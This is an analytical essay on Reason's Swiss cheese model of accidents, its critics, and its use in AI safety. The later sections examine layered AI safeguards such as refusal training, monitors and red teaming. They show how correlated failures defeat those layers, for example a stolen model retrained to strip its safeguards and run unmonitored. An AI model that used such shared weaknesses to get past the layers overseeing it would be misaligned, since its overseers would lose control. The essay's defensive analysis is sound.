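# The Swiss cheese model in AI safety and its critics

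## What is the Swiss cheese model of accidents?

The Swiss cheese model is an account of how accidents happen in systems with many safeguards. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed it from the late 1980s onward in research on accidents in nuclear plants and aircraft. The model's diagram shows slices of cheese standing one behind another between a hazard and the people or property it could harm. Each slice represents a layer of protection, and each hole represents a weakness in that layer. An arrow through a hole in every slice shows the path from the hazard to the harm. AI safety researchers often use the model to explain how to guard against dangerous AI, so its merits and faults matter to their work too.

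AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry by the US government's agency for healthcare research, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. One slice is a convention for marking left and right on X-rays. Another is a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a third is a check of the records and the signed site in the operating room. A surgeon removes the wrong kidney only if all three safeguards fail.

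In *Human error*, an article in the *British Medical Journal*, Reason (2000) described layers of defense that include engineered devices such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and anesthetists, and procedures. He noted that, unlike the holes in real cheese, the holes in these layers constantly open, shut and move. For example, a technician who disconnects an alarm for an afternoon opens a hole until it is reconnected. A hole in one layer usually does no damage, because the next layer stops the hazard. Harm follows when holes in many layers line up, perhaps only for a moment.

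### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason traced the holes to two sources. An active failure is an error or violation by someone in direct contact with the system, and its effect is immediate and usually short-lived. At the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986, for example, the operators broke procedures and switched off one safety system after another. A latent condition is a weakness that design, management or regulation created earlier, and it can lie dormant for years. In Reason's view, any strategic decision can create such a weakness, whether or not the decision was a mistake.

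Some latent conditions, such as understaffing, fatigue or time pressure, make errors by front-line staff more likely. Others are themselves long-lasting holes, like an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. Reason thought latent conditions were a better target for prevention than active failures. A manager can find out that a ward is short of nurses, but can't foresee exactly which slip a tired nurse will make. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even if people swat them one by one, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

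Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, supported this emphasis with an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collected event reports from power companies. The institute had examined 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes, attributing 52% to human performance and 33% to design. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of all the causes. He did not show his calculation, but failures to follow procedures made up 16% of the human performance problems, and 16% of 52% is about 8%. If he reached the figure that way, he attributed the other human performance problems, including lack of knowledge, to people other than the operators. That is defensible, but sorting the same reports differently would have given the operators a larger share.

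### From a pub napkin to a medical journal

Reason studied everyday mistakes before he turned to disasters. In the early 1970s, with a hungry cat howling at the door, he spooned cat food into his teapot. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model and its critics, reports that the slip did not seem random to him, because he was doing two similar things at once. He began to collect everyday errors and sort them into types. Several large accidents followed in the 1980s, including the gas leak at Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In their official reports, investigators increasingly focused on the organization rather than on the person who had made the immediate error.

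By 1988, before he had published a drawing of the model, Reason had likened hidden weaknesses to "resident pathogens", the germs or disorders that a body can carry for years until outside stress turns them into disease. An accident, like a heart attack, happens only when several necessary factors combine, none of which is sufficient alone.

The drawing dates from an evening in 1987. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, was staying with Reason, who was struggling with the book that became *Human Error* (1990). Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub to show what a healthy organization consists of, and Reason added the holes.

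In the 1990 paper, Reason listed five original planes: senior decision makers, line management, preconditions such as reliable equipment and skilled staff, the productive work itself, and defenses. Only the defenses are protections in the ordinary sense. The drawing showed how a poor decision at the top can lead, through the levels below, to an unsafe act, which the defenses may or may not stop. In the later drawings that people know today, every slice is a defense, and the organization is shown elsewhere or left out.

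The vocabulary also changed. The relevant chapter of *Human Error* is titled *Latent errors and systems disasters*, and the paper of the same year uses the term latent "failures". Wreathall later persuaded Reason to use "conditions" instead, arguing that a decision can create a weakness without being an error.

Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. Reason published a drawing under that name in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), and a very similar one appears in his 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. Larouzee and Le Coze therefore seem to date the Swiss cheese version a little late when they trace it to the 2000 article.

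### The two drawings of 1997

That book contains two drawings. Hopkins (2023), a safety researcher at the Australian National University, sets them side by side in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, a defense of the model.

Reason's more detailed drawing shows four failing barriers above a triangle containing the causes of the failures: unsafe acts by front-line staff, then conditions in the local workplace, then the arrangements of the organization. One route leads from the organization through the workplace to an unsafe act, which creates a hole in a barrier. A second route leads from latent conditions to the barriers without involving front-line staff.

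The streamlined drawing keeps the barriers but drops the triangle. Its labels attribute some holes to active failures and others to latent conditions, but it doesn't show where either comes from. Hopkins finds it less helpful for that reason, and supposes that it became the better known of the two because it looks more like cheese. An investigator using the elaborated drawing has to ask why a pilot erred and who set the pilot's schedule, while one using the streamlined drawing can stop after finding and naming a hole. The simple picture also gave Reason little defense against safety scientists who later attacked his model as a mere chain of events.

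The Challenger accident illustrates the second route. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. As Hopkins points out, no unsafe act by the crew contributed to the accident, which resulted from decisions that managers made before the launch. In his 1990 paper, Reason gave the unusually low temperature of the night before as a local trigger, meaning a passing circumstance that turns a standing weakness into an accident. In 1998 he placed Challenger among the disasters in which safeguards had eroded gradually while little went wrong. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, reports on accidents like this one led him in 1993 to add a separate arrow, running from management decisions straight to the barriers, to an earlier version of the drawing. In the revised model, an accident could happen without an error at the controls, though such errors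 were still common.

The 2000 article simplified the picture again. Its text explains active failures and latent conditions, but its figure shows only slices, holes and an arrow, with the words "hazards" and "losses" at the two ends. Many doctors and nurses first encountered the model in this version.

### How health workers read the picture

Thomas Perneger, of the University of Geneva, ran a survey at a healthcare quality conference in Amsterdam and on the internet to find out whether people who used the picture agreed on what it meant (Perneger, 2005, *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*). He showed people the 2000 figure, hid the two remaining labels, and asked them to tick every statement that fitted each part. Of the 159 people who returned usable answers, he analyzed the 85 who called themselves very or quite familiar with the model. They came from 31 countries, and most had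 worked in quality management.

| Reading of the picture | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients from harm | 71.8% |
| A hole is a weakness in defenses against error | 63.5% |
| A hole is a latent error | 32.9% |
| A hole is an unsafe act | 20.0% |
| The arrow is the path from hazard to patient harm | 48.2% |
| The arrow is the patient's route through the health care system | 34.1% |
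| An active error appears as one of the holes | 30.6% |
| Plugging a hole makes the system safer | 89.4% |
| Adding a slice makes the system safer | 31.8% |

Perneger regarded every reading in the table as compatible with the model except the one about the patient's route. On average, respondents judged 15.3 of 23 statements as he did, or about two thirds. Random ticking would have scored 11.5, and ticking nothing would have scored slightly more, 12, because he considered 12 of the statements wrong. Respondents who called themselves very familiar with the model did no better than those who were only quite familiar. Nine in ten of the whole group still found the model quite or very useful.

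The sample was a small group of volunteers, and Perneger wrote the questionnaire himself without testing its reliability or validity. He also decided which answers were right, and reclassified two statements as ambiguous after other experts advised him. The survey therefore cannot establish how common each misreading is among health workers in general. It does show that people who feel familiar with the picture can still disagree about what its parts mean. Respondents did worst on details that the 2000 figure leaves out, and few recognized a hole as somebody's unsafe act or as an old, hidden error.

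### Defense in depth and the arithmetic of layers

People often confuse the model with defense in depth, the design principle of using several protections so that safety survives the failure of some. Wreathall brought the principle with him from nuclear engineering, and *Accident theory and models* (Kjellén and Albrechtsen, 2017) notes that the model originally illustrated layers of barriers based on it. But defense in depth is advice to designers, while the Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen despite the protections they build, so someone can accept the model and still doubt that another layer would help.

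Reason himself called defenses in depth a mixed blessing in 1998. They make a bad accident much less likely, but they also make the system harder to see into. Operators end up far from the process they control, no single person understands the whole system, and latent conditions build up unnoticed. He had written in 1990 that more engineering fixes would not solve this problem. He also did not think removing layers was the answer, because a simpler system with fewer defenses can fail from fewer hidden weaknesses.

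The case for many layers usually rests on a rule of probability. If layers fail independently of one another, the chance that all of them fail together is the product of their separate chances:

P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Three layers that each miss one hazard in a hundred would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent. But if a condition that occurs one time in a thousand defeats all three layers at once, together they would fail about one time in a thousand, which is a thousand times more often than independent layers would. Tests of a single layer would hardly reveal the problem, because its failure rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.1%.

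Reason relied on the intuition behind this rule but did not calculate with it. In 1990 he called the chance that one isolated act would penetrate every layer of a well-protected system "vanishingly small", and he later explained the rarity of large accidents by the number of layers and the constant movement of the holes. Some readers, including Perneger in a summary of the model, took the holes to open and close at random, but Reason wrote that they do so according to local circumstances. Such circumstances can affect several layers together.

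Reason also named a shared cause, a single condition that defeats several layers at once. He argued in 1998 that because the layers are spread across an organization, only something equally widespread can weaken them all. The most likely candidate is the organization's safety culture, its shared beliefs and habits about danger. A poor culture leads to more errors and violations at the front line, and it creates longer-lasting holes through neglected maintenance and training. Worst of all, in his view, it lets people tolerate holes they already know about. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, for example, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings, but they repeatedly put other matters first.

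Hopkins writes more bluntly that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, and that extremely improbable coincidence has little to do with it. He adds that real barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, citing his own study of the Gulf of Mexico oil well blowout. He does not count this against the model. That seems fair for the elaborated drawing, which places the organization underneath all four barriers, where a shared cause would sit. The streamlined drawing has no place for a shared cause, so a reader who knows only that version sees separate slices with nothing connecting them.

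## What do Leveson and Hollnagel object to, and how do Reason's defenders reply?

The best-known critics of the Swiss cheese model are Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist. Both consider it too simple for modern systems. Leveson would replace it with an approach that treats safety as a problem of control, and Hollnagel with one that studies how ordinary work varies from day to day. Both fault Reason for explaining accidents as a chain of causes and effects, and each accuses the other of doing the same.

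### A row of dominoes

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, argues that Reason's model is Herbert Heinrich's 1931 domino model with slices of cheese in place of dominoes. Heinrich drew an accident as a row of five dominoes, which stood for a worker's background, a personal fault, an unsafe act or condition, the accident and the injury. In both models, Leveson writes, failures follow one another in a fixed order, and each is necessary and sufficient for the next. Engineers usually draw such chains with boxes and arrows. In her example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. She considers Reason's version less general than box-and-arrow diagrams because it concentrates on human error.

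Leveson had already made the domino charge and four others in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), and Hopkins replies to all five. A falling domino knocks over the next one, but a hole in one slice does not make a hole in the next. In Reason's model, the next layer usually holds. Hopkins explains the difference by distinguishing sufficient causes from necessary ones. A sufficient cause, such as the fall of the first domino, inevitably brings about its outcome as long as nothing else changes. Without a necessary cause, the outcome would not have happened. Each failed barrier is a necessary cause of the accident, but none is sufficient by itself.

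Knowing the necessary causes of an accident is enough for prevention, because correcting any one of them would have stopped it. But the list of necessary causes is endless and includes even the injured worker's coming to work that day, so Hopkins recommends looking for the ones that somebody can control. His answer to the domino charge seems right. Leveson also doubts that the picture can represent a combination of failures, but it does, because the arrow needs a hole in every slice to get through.

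The other four charges are that the model focuses on a single root cause, emphasizes human error, gives too little weight to systemic factors, and does not allow for groundwork laid years before an accident. Hopkins replies that Reason's elaborated drawing allows for several organizational causes at once and shows how they lead to unsafe acts. The concept of latent conditions already covers old weaknesses.

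Some safety specialists have made nearly the opposite complaint about human error. Larouzee and Le Coze quote a group who warned in 2004 that investigations based on the model could become a "witch-hunt" for culprits far from the accident, even when the main cause was an ordinary mistake at the front line. Reason himself had worried about this in 1997. If some users blame operators too much and others blame managers too much, the problem is probably how people apply the model.

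### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A harder objection to answer is that accidents can happen even when every part works. Leveson writes that the most common accident models assume that failed components cause accidents, so engineers can prevent them by making components reliable or planning for their failure. She thinks this was true of fairly simple electromechanical machines but isn't true of systems that depend on software. Software doesn't wear out, but it can cause an accident by following instructions that don't suit the situation.

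NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, is the standard example. Sensors in the lander's legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. Engineers knew that the jolt of the legs unfolding during the descent could produce a brief false signal. Investigators concluded that the software most probably stored this signal and acted on it when it began checking for touchdown, about 40 meters above the ground, so the engines stopped and the lander fell. They could not confirm this because the lander sent no data during its descent.

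On this account, the legs, the sensors and the software all worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact. More reliable parts would not have helped, and a backup computer running the same software would have shut off the engines too.

A defender of Reason could still describe the loss in his terms. Latent conditions include design decisions, so the slices could be the written requirements, the design review and the tests, each with a hole that let the problem through. But this is much easier to do after the crash than before it. An engineer using the model would look for weaknesses in protections, while the danger here lay in the connection between two parts that were working properly. Hopkins's five replies do not address this objection.

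### How STAMP and STPA work

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It attributes accidents to inadequate control of the whole system, whether or not any part failed. An analysis starts from a safety constraint, a condition the system must always meet. For the lander, one constraint was that the engines must not stop before touchdown.

A controller, which can be a person, a computer or an organization, enforces the constraint by acting on a process through control actions. Feedback is information about the effects of those actions. To choose an action, the controller also needs a model of the process, meaning assumptions about how the process works and what state it is in. The lander's software was a controller, the command to stop the engines was a control action, and the signals from the legs were feedback. The false signal made the software's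 model wrong by causing it to record a landing that had not happened. The software then stopped the engines, which would have been correct after a landing but was disastrous while the spacecraft was still descending.

Leveson gives other examples of the same mismatch, such as a military pilot who mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one and fires at it. She also arranges these control loops in a hierarchy. Managers control the work of operators, regulators control companies, and each level depends on reports from the level below. Poor reports can leave a regulator with a picture of a chemical plant as wrong as the software's model of the lander. Leveson counts culture, insurance and incentives as forms of control, along with orders, because they also shape what people do.

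The loops can also show how a system becomes more dangerous over time. In Leveson's account of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more often. Under that pressure and budget cuts, NASA reduced its safety work. No accident followed for a while, so the reductions seemed harmless, which encouraged more of them. Reason also wrote about safeguards that erode while little goes wrong, but his drawing does not show how erosion can lead to more erosion.

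STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, uses STAMP to look for hazards before an accident. The analyst lists the control actions in a system and asks how each could be unsafe. There are four ways:

- The controller does not take an action that safety requires. For example, the software leaves the engines running after touchdown, and the lander tips over.
- The controller takes an action that creates a hazard, such as stopping the engines in midair.
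- The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order. The engines might start too late to slow the lander down.
- The controller stops an action too soon or continues it for too long. The engines might start on time but burn too briefly.

The analyst then works out what could lead the controller to do each of these things. Asking why the software might stop the engines in midair directs attention to the signals it uses to detect a landing. That would have given engineers a reason to check the unfolding legs, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone would have thought of them. Leveson reports that evaluations have found the tools built on STAMP much more effective than older ones, though she is their main developer.

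### Hollnagel and the variation in ordinary work

Hollnagel, by contrast, objects that Reason's model explains accidents by looking for what was broken or degraded. In a 2004 book, as Larouzee and Le Coze relate, he sorted accident models into three classes. Simple linear models explain an accident by a series of events in a fixed order, so prevention means removing a cause. Complex linear models, which he also calls epidemiological, explain it by a combination of latent conditions and unsafe acts, so prevention means strengthening the defenses. In systemic models, causes and effects interact and change over time. Hollnagel put Reason's model in the complex linear class, so unlike Leveson, he credits it with an advance on simple chains.

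Hollnagel holds that things go right and go wrong for much the same reasons. No procedure covers every detail of a job, and people rarely have all the time, information and equipment they need, so they adjust their work to the circumstances, but only approximately. These adjustments usually work because colleagues know what to expect and can compensate. Occasionally, several adjustments coincide and amplify one another until the result is far out of proportion to any of them. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, by analogy with the way vibrations build up in a physical system.

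His Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, traces how this happens. The analyst describes an activity as a set of functions and draws each one as a hexagon whose corners stand for its input, output, timing, controls, preconditions and resources. Lines connect the corners where one function depends on another. The analyst then considers how each function normally varies and how the variations could combine.

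Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs out of a drug and sends a stronger version, correctly labeled. A nurse short of time measures out the usual volume, and a busy colleague checks the drug's name but not its strength. Both shortcuts are reasonable and work on most days, but this time the patient receives a double dose. An investigator using the Swiss cheese model would probably mark the measuring and the checking as two holes, and would struggle to describe the pharmacy's substitution as one. With FRAM, the investigator would also ask why the shortcuts usually work and how the pharmacy's change made them dangerous.

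### What Reason thought the model was for

Hollnagel did not dismiss the model altogether. In 2006 he, Reason and Jean Pariès, a French safety consultant, published *Revisiting the "Swiss Cheese" Model of Accidents*, a report for EUROCONTROL, the organization that coordinates European air traffic. They described an accident as an unlikely and often unforeseeable combination of factors from different levels of a system. According to Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, the report also explains that the model is not meant to suggest that the causes must follow one another in time.

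In the report, Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the model, but added that it "was never intended to be a scientific model on that level". He also did not intend it as a detailed method for analyzing accidents. Other critics had complained that the model doesn't explain what the holes are in a real workplace or why they line up, and the report treats that complaint as unjustified. For investigators who want more guidance, other people have built methods on the model that supply categories of causes.

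This is a reasonable defense of a teaching aid, but it limits what anyone can claim for the model, because a picture that fits every accident cannot show which explanation of a particular accident is correct. Reason seems to have accepted this limit. He wrote in 2008 that he still regarded the model as systemic, but that practical usefulness mattered more than finding a single right view of accidents.

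Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model on similar grounds. They argue that it is systemic because it includes senior decision makers as well as front-line staff, and that people with different expertise can use the same picture even if they interpret it differently. In their view, Reason and Hollnagel mainly differ in their metaphors. Reason compared hidden weaknesses in a system to germs in a body, while Hollnagel pictures people who keep adapting and whose actions combine in unexpected ways. They see no reason to assume that the more complex model is always more useful.

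Larouzee and Le Coze also discuss the critics' motives, though they admit that scientific and commercial motives are hard to separate. Researchers make reputations by challenging established authors, and consultants with something else to sell have reason to attack a popular model. But Reason also worked as a consultant, in a company he founded with Wreathall, and whether a criticism is correct doesn't depend on either side's motives.

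### The critics against each other

Leveson wrote *Safety III* mainly to attack Hollnagel. She argues that functional resonance is just another chain of events, made up of variations in work instead of failures of parts. She writes that it may explain some human errors, but not brakes that fail because fluid has leaked out. She finds FRAM diagrams almost identical to a notation from the 1960s. She looked for a published FRAM analysis of a complex real system and found none. She acknowledges, however, that she has no experience with the method and cannot evaluate it.

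Hollnagel had described STAMP as a "composite linear" method. Leveson replies that this is completely wrong, because STAMP is a model rather than a method and does not explain losses as chains of failures. They disagree partly because they use the terms differently. She uses "linear" to mean that causes follow one another in sequence, whereas he often uses "nonlinear" for effects that are out of proportion to their causes. An accident can be nonlinear in his sense and linear in hers, so calling a model linear is not very informative unless the speaker specifies the meaning.

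### Who says that the barriers are independent?

Leveson explicitly objects that the Swiss cheese model treats its layers as independent. In a 2011 article that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she wrote that the model assumes independent barriers and some randomness in whether the holes line up, and she repeats the point about independence in *Safety III*. Hollnagel classes the model as complex linear because of how it combines latent conditions with unsafe acts. People often credit him with Leveson's objection too, but neither that classification nor the principles of FRAM include a claim that Reason's barriers are independent. Sidney Dekker, another critic, comes closer to Leveson's objection when he faults models that assume independent subsystems.

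Leveson supports the charge with the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where toxic gas escaped from a chemical plant and killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit to make the chemical less reactive, a scrubber to neutralize escaping gas, a flare tower to burn what the scrubber missed, and a water curtain to catch the rest. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have made such a release look practically impossible. But demand for the chemical had fallen, and the company was cutting costs. It had halved the operating and maintenance staff and switched off the refrigeration. The scrubber and the flare tower were out of service for lack of maintenance. Auditors had noted the deficiencies two years earlier, but nobody had corrected them.

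Leveson is right about the danger, but Reason also described it when he said that a poor safety culture can weaken every layer at once. Her objection therefore applies less to his theory than to the simple picture, and to anyone who relies on that picture to multiply failure rates. Hopkins grants that one barrier can bring down the rest, in which case they do fall like dominoes, but he doesn't blame the model for this. His reply defends Reason but doesn't give designers a way to find out which of their own barriers depend on one another.

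### One derailment, three methods

Underwood and Waterson compared the approaches by applying them to a real accident, the derailment of an express train near Grayrigg in northern England on February 23, 2007. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously injured. The train derailed at a set of points, where movable rails guide trains from one track to another and bars hold those rails the right distance apart. A joint on one bar had failed. Because a gap between the rails was also too wide, passing wheels began to strike a movable rail, and the repeated blows broke the remaining bars. An inspection five days before the derailment should have caught the damage, but the manager who had volunteered to do it forgot to check that part of the track.

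The researchers analyzed the official accident report with a method that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had adapted from the Swiss cheese model, with AcciMap, and with a method based on STAMP. AcciMap, devised by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, charts decisions and events at every level from government down to equipment.

| | ATSB method | AcciMap | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main findings | Network Rail's approach to maintenance weakened many safeguards | Management decisions on risk and maintenance affected many lower levels | Maintenance teams had no training on the correct gap, and the signaling system could not detect the failure |
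| What it left out or could not settle | How missing feedback affected managers; the structure of the system | How missing feedback affected managers; the structure of the system | Whether years of reorganization had raised the risk |
| Presentation | One chart | One chart | Several documents |
| Time needed | About half as long as STAMP | About half as long as STAMP | About twice as long as the others |

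All three methods led the researchers to look beyond the forgotten inspection to the company that ran the railway. STAMP gave the clearest account of who controlled what and which information they lacked, but the two charts were easier to understand. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the Swiss cheese model remains a viable basis for accident analysis and that the choice of method involves trade-offs.

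The ATSB chart showed one organizational weakness affecting many safeguards, which counts against the claim that a model descended from Reason's must overlook shared causes. But the Australian investigators had added arrows between causes, which the simple picture lacks, and the researchers added a level for the regulator. The comparison also covered only one accident, each researcher's judgment affected the results, and all three analyses relied on facts that official investigators had already collected. Most importantly, the Grayrigg derailment began with broken parts, so studying it could not show how well a Swiss cheese method handles an accident like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

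## How did AI safety take up the model, and what did it change?

An early use of the Swiss cheese model in AI safety was to illustrate a research program. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of making machine learning safe into four areas, which one figure presents as slices of cheese. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual events. Monitoring research helps people notice hazards and misuse. Alignment research aims to give systems goals that match human values. Systemic safety research deals with a system's surroundings, such as the security of the computers it runs on.

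In Reason's later drawings, a slice is a defense that can stop a hazard, such as an alarm. The slices in the 2021 figure are areas of research, which can stop a hazard only after someone builds their results into a system, so the figure is really about where to direct research effort. A system with good goals could still misapply them in an unfamiliar situation. Attackers could trick it or break into its software, and people might need to watch for abilities that nobody expected. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that safety requires research in all four areas. Their conclusion follows if each area covers some danger that the others miss, whether or not the areas fail independently. Hendrycks and colleagues call the figure "highly simplified" and attach no failure rates to it.

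The paper doesn't explain what a hole in a field of research would be. The closest it comes is an appendix table that matches 12 research problems with five kinds of hazard, including rare extreme events and deception. Research on learning human values, for example, is matched with only one of the five. The paper also describes the research areas as interdependent. Anomaly detectors would help people spot cyberattacks, catch systems that exploit flaws in their stated goals, and trigger fail-safes, so a flaw in the detectors could weaken several slices.

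The paper does not cite Reason. It cites Leveson's 2011 book, but only to support the point that engineers make many critical safety decisions early in development. Even so, the introduction contains an argument much like hers. Safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect that methods for software will not carry over to machine learning.

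### From research areas to safeguards

Dan Hendrycks, the lead researcher, directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In a 2023 talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, he again urged researchers to pursue several approaches rather than one "monolithic solution". Later that year, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, made the slices into things an AI developer can do or have: safety culture, red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), anomaly detection, information security and transparency.

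That paper also calls the model a safe design principle, which describes defense in depth better than it describes Reason's account of accidents. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) likewise treats the model as aviation's name for layered defense, next to biosecurity's "web of prevention". The paper supports the case for many layers with a 1961 accident near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in which a bomber carrying nuclear weapons broke up in the air and only the final safety mechanism held. The accident is a good argument against relying on a few layers, but it is also an example of a shared cause, because the breakup of the plane alone defeated the other mechanisms.

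The fullest treatment of the model is in Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. He defines a hole as a way to bypass a defense, and advises designers to add slices or shrink the holes. His account leaves out active failures and latent conditions, so students don't learn where the holes come from.

The textbook's drawing also includes safety culture as one of the slices. Reason thought a poor safety culture was the most likely shared cause of holes in several slices, but drawing it as a single slice seems to imply that a weak culture would leave the others intact. In practice, a company that tolerated known dangers would probably also ignore its red team's findings and neglect its security.

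### Does each new layer remove 90% of the remaining risk?

Hendrycks puts numbers on the model, writing that in many cases it seems reasonable to assume that another layer eliminates about 90% of the remaining risk. He measures this in "nines of reliability". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. In his example, additional training teaches an AI model to refuse 90% of harmful requests. An "artificial conscience" makes the model less likely to harm people in pursuit of its objective, but fails 10% of the time. AI watchdogs, which monitor AI systems in use, catch 90% of cases of bad behavior.

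If the three layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. But the example gives each layer's success rate against everything it faces, while the claim depends on its success rate against what gets past the earlier layers. A request that gets past the first layer may be unusually well disguised, and the same disguise might get it past the next one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), by Dung and Mai, is more careful because it states the assumption of independence before multiplying failure rates.

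In partial defense, Hendrycks writes that layers like these "aim at largely different areas", namely robustness, control and monitoring. That makes some shared failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. For example, a thief who stole a copy of the AI model could retrain it to accept harmful requests, remove its conscience, and run it without a watchdog.

Suppose that such a shared cause is present with probability c and defeats every layer. When it is absent, the layers fail independently, each with probability q. If each layer still has an overall failure rate of p, then:

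p = c + (1 − c)q, so q = (p − c)/(1 − c)

The chance that n layers all fail is:

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

If c is zero, this is the ordinary product pⁿ. If c equals p, the layers fail only through the shared cause, so ten layers are no better than one. The table uses p = 0.1 and c = 0.01, which makes q about 0.091.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause | Remaining risk removed by the last layer, with the shared cause |
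|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0182 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 6% |

With the shared cause, three layers fail almost 11 times as often as independent ones would, and adding more layers can't bring the rate below 0.01. Halving c would cut the three-layer rate to about 0.0059, a far larger reduction than a fourth layer would bring. Even a shared cause with a probability of 0.001 would nearly double the three-layer failure rate, from 0.001 to about 0.002.

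The textbook's layers are hypothetical, so nobody can say what c is for them. A real shared cause may also defeat only two of the layers, or just make failures more likely, in which case additional layers would help more. But the 90% rule is still a poor default, because it is most wrong for designers who already have several layers and are deciding whether to add another.

The calculation favors safeguards that depend on different things. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component would not defeat them all.

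Multiplying the rates also works only for a hazard that has to get through every layer. If an AI system does something harmful on its own while carrying out a harmless request, the training to refuse harmful requests doesn't apply. That leaves two layers, with a combined failure rate of 0.01 even if they are independent.

A new layer can also weaken an old one. Hendrycks himself notes that diligent operators may become less careful when they think a machine has taken over part of their job. Suppose a human reviewer misses 10% of dangerous outputs, and the company adds an automatic monitor that also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, the two together should miss 1%. But if the reviewer relaxes and begins to miss 40%, they will miss 4%.

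### The case against the model in the same chapter

A few pages after introducing the model, Hendrycks writes that safety engineers largely consider it and similar approaches "overly simplistic and outdated". He groups it with bow tie diagrams, which separate measures that prevent an accident from measures that limit the harm, and fault trees, which work backward from an accident to its possible causes. He thinks these three component failure models can be useful for some systems but are inadequate for complex systems of people and technology.

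His reasons come largely from Leveson. Accidents can happen without any part failing, as with the Mars Polar Lander. Feedback loops can also make it impossible to trace an accident to one root cause. His example is a program that ranks advertisements by how often people click on them. People click more on whatever is at the top, so if the program underestimates this effect, it may keep a poor advertisement there because of clicks that came only from its position.

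The remaining objection is that background conditions can matter more than particular events. At a crowded party where guests keep spilling drinks, a larger room would help more than asking the clumsiest guests to be careful.

Hendrycks repeats Leveson's charges that such models reduce accidents to chains of events, look for a root cause, often blame human error, and neglect systemic factors. He also repeats half of another of her points, that high reliability is not sufficient for safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies seven of her lessons to AI, includes the other half, that high reliability is not necessary either. Hendrycks's list of objections omits her charge that the Swiss cheese model treats barriers as independent, which is the charge most relevant to his 90% rule. Hollnagel does not appear in the discussion or in the book's index.

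Students get little sign that anyone disputes these criticisms. *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, a page of review questions on the textbook's website, asks them to explain why chain-of-events reasoning makes the models unhelpful for complex systems. But Hopkins had disputed this criticism, arguing that in Reason's model one failed barrier does not cause the next to fail.

The charge about human error is also hard to reconcile with the textbook's source for the model, Reason's 1990 paper, which attributed only about 8% of the causes of nuclear plant events to operators. The textbook distinguishes the "sharp end" of a system, where accidents happen, from the "blunt end", the conditions behind them. This is close to Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions, but the textbook presents it as a correction to models like his.

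Other writers on AI have also made doubtful criticisms of the Swiss cheese model. Reason thought that the holes moved with local circumstances, but *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, describes the model as one "in which failure is assumed to be random".

The textbook presents STAMP and several other systemic approaches as alternatives. One is the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. On this view, extra safeguards can make a system less safe by adding complexity. For example, two monitoring systems might give an operator contradictory instructions.

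Hendrycks illustrates the systemic view with a race between AI developers. One company cuts spending on information security, a powerful AI system leaks, and someone uses it to release a deadly pathogen. Reason's elaborated drawing could represent this accident, because it traces holes in barriers back to decisions by managers. But a model with feedback loops would better represent the race itself, in which one company's lower standards push its rivals to lower theirs.

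In the textbook, Hendrycks still recommends defense in depth and other design principles as a first step, as long as designers avoid too much complexity. He combines them with broader measures such as regulation and reducing competitive pressure.

### The International AI Safety Report and developers' safeguards

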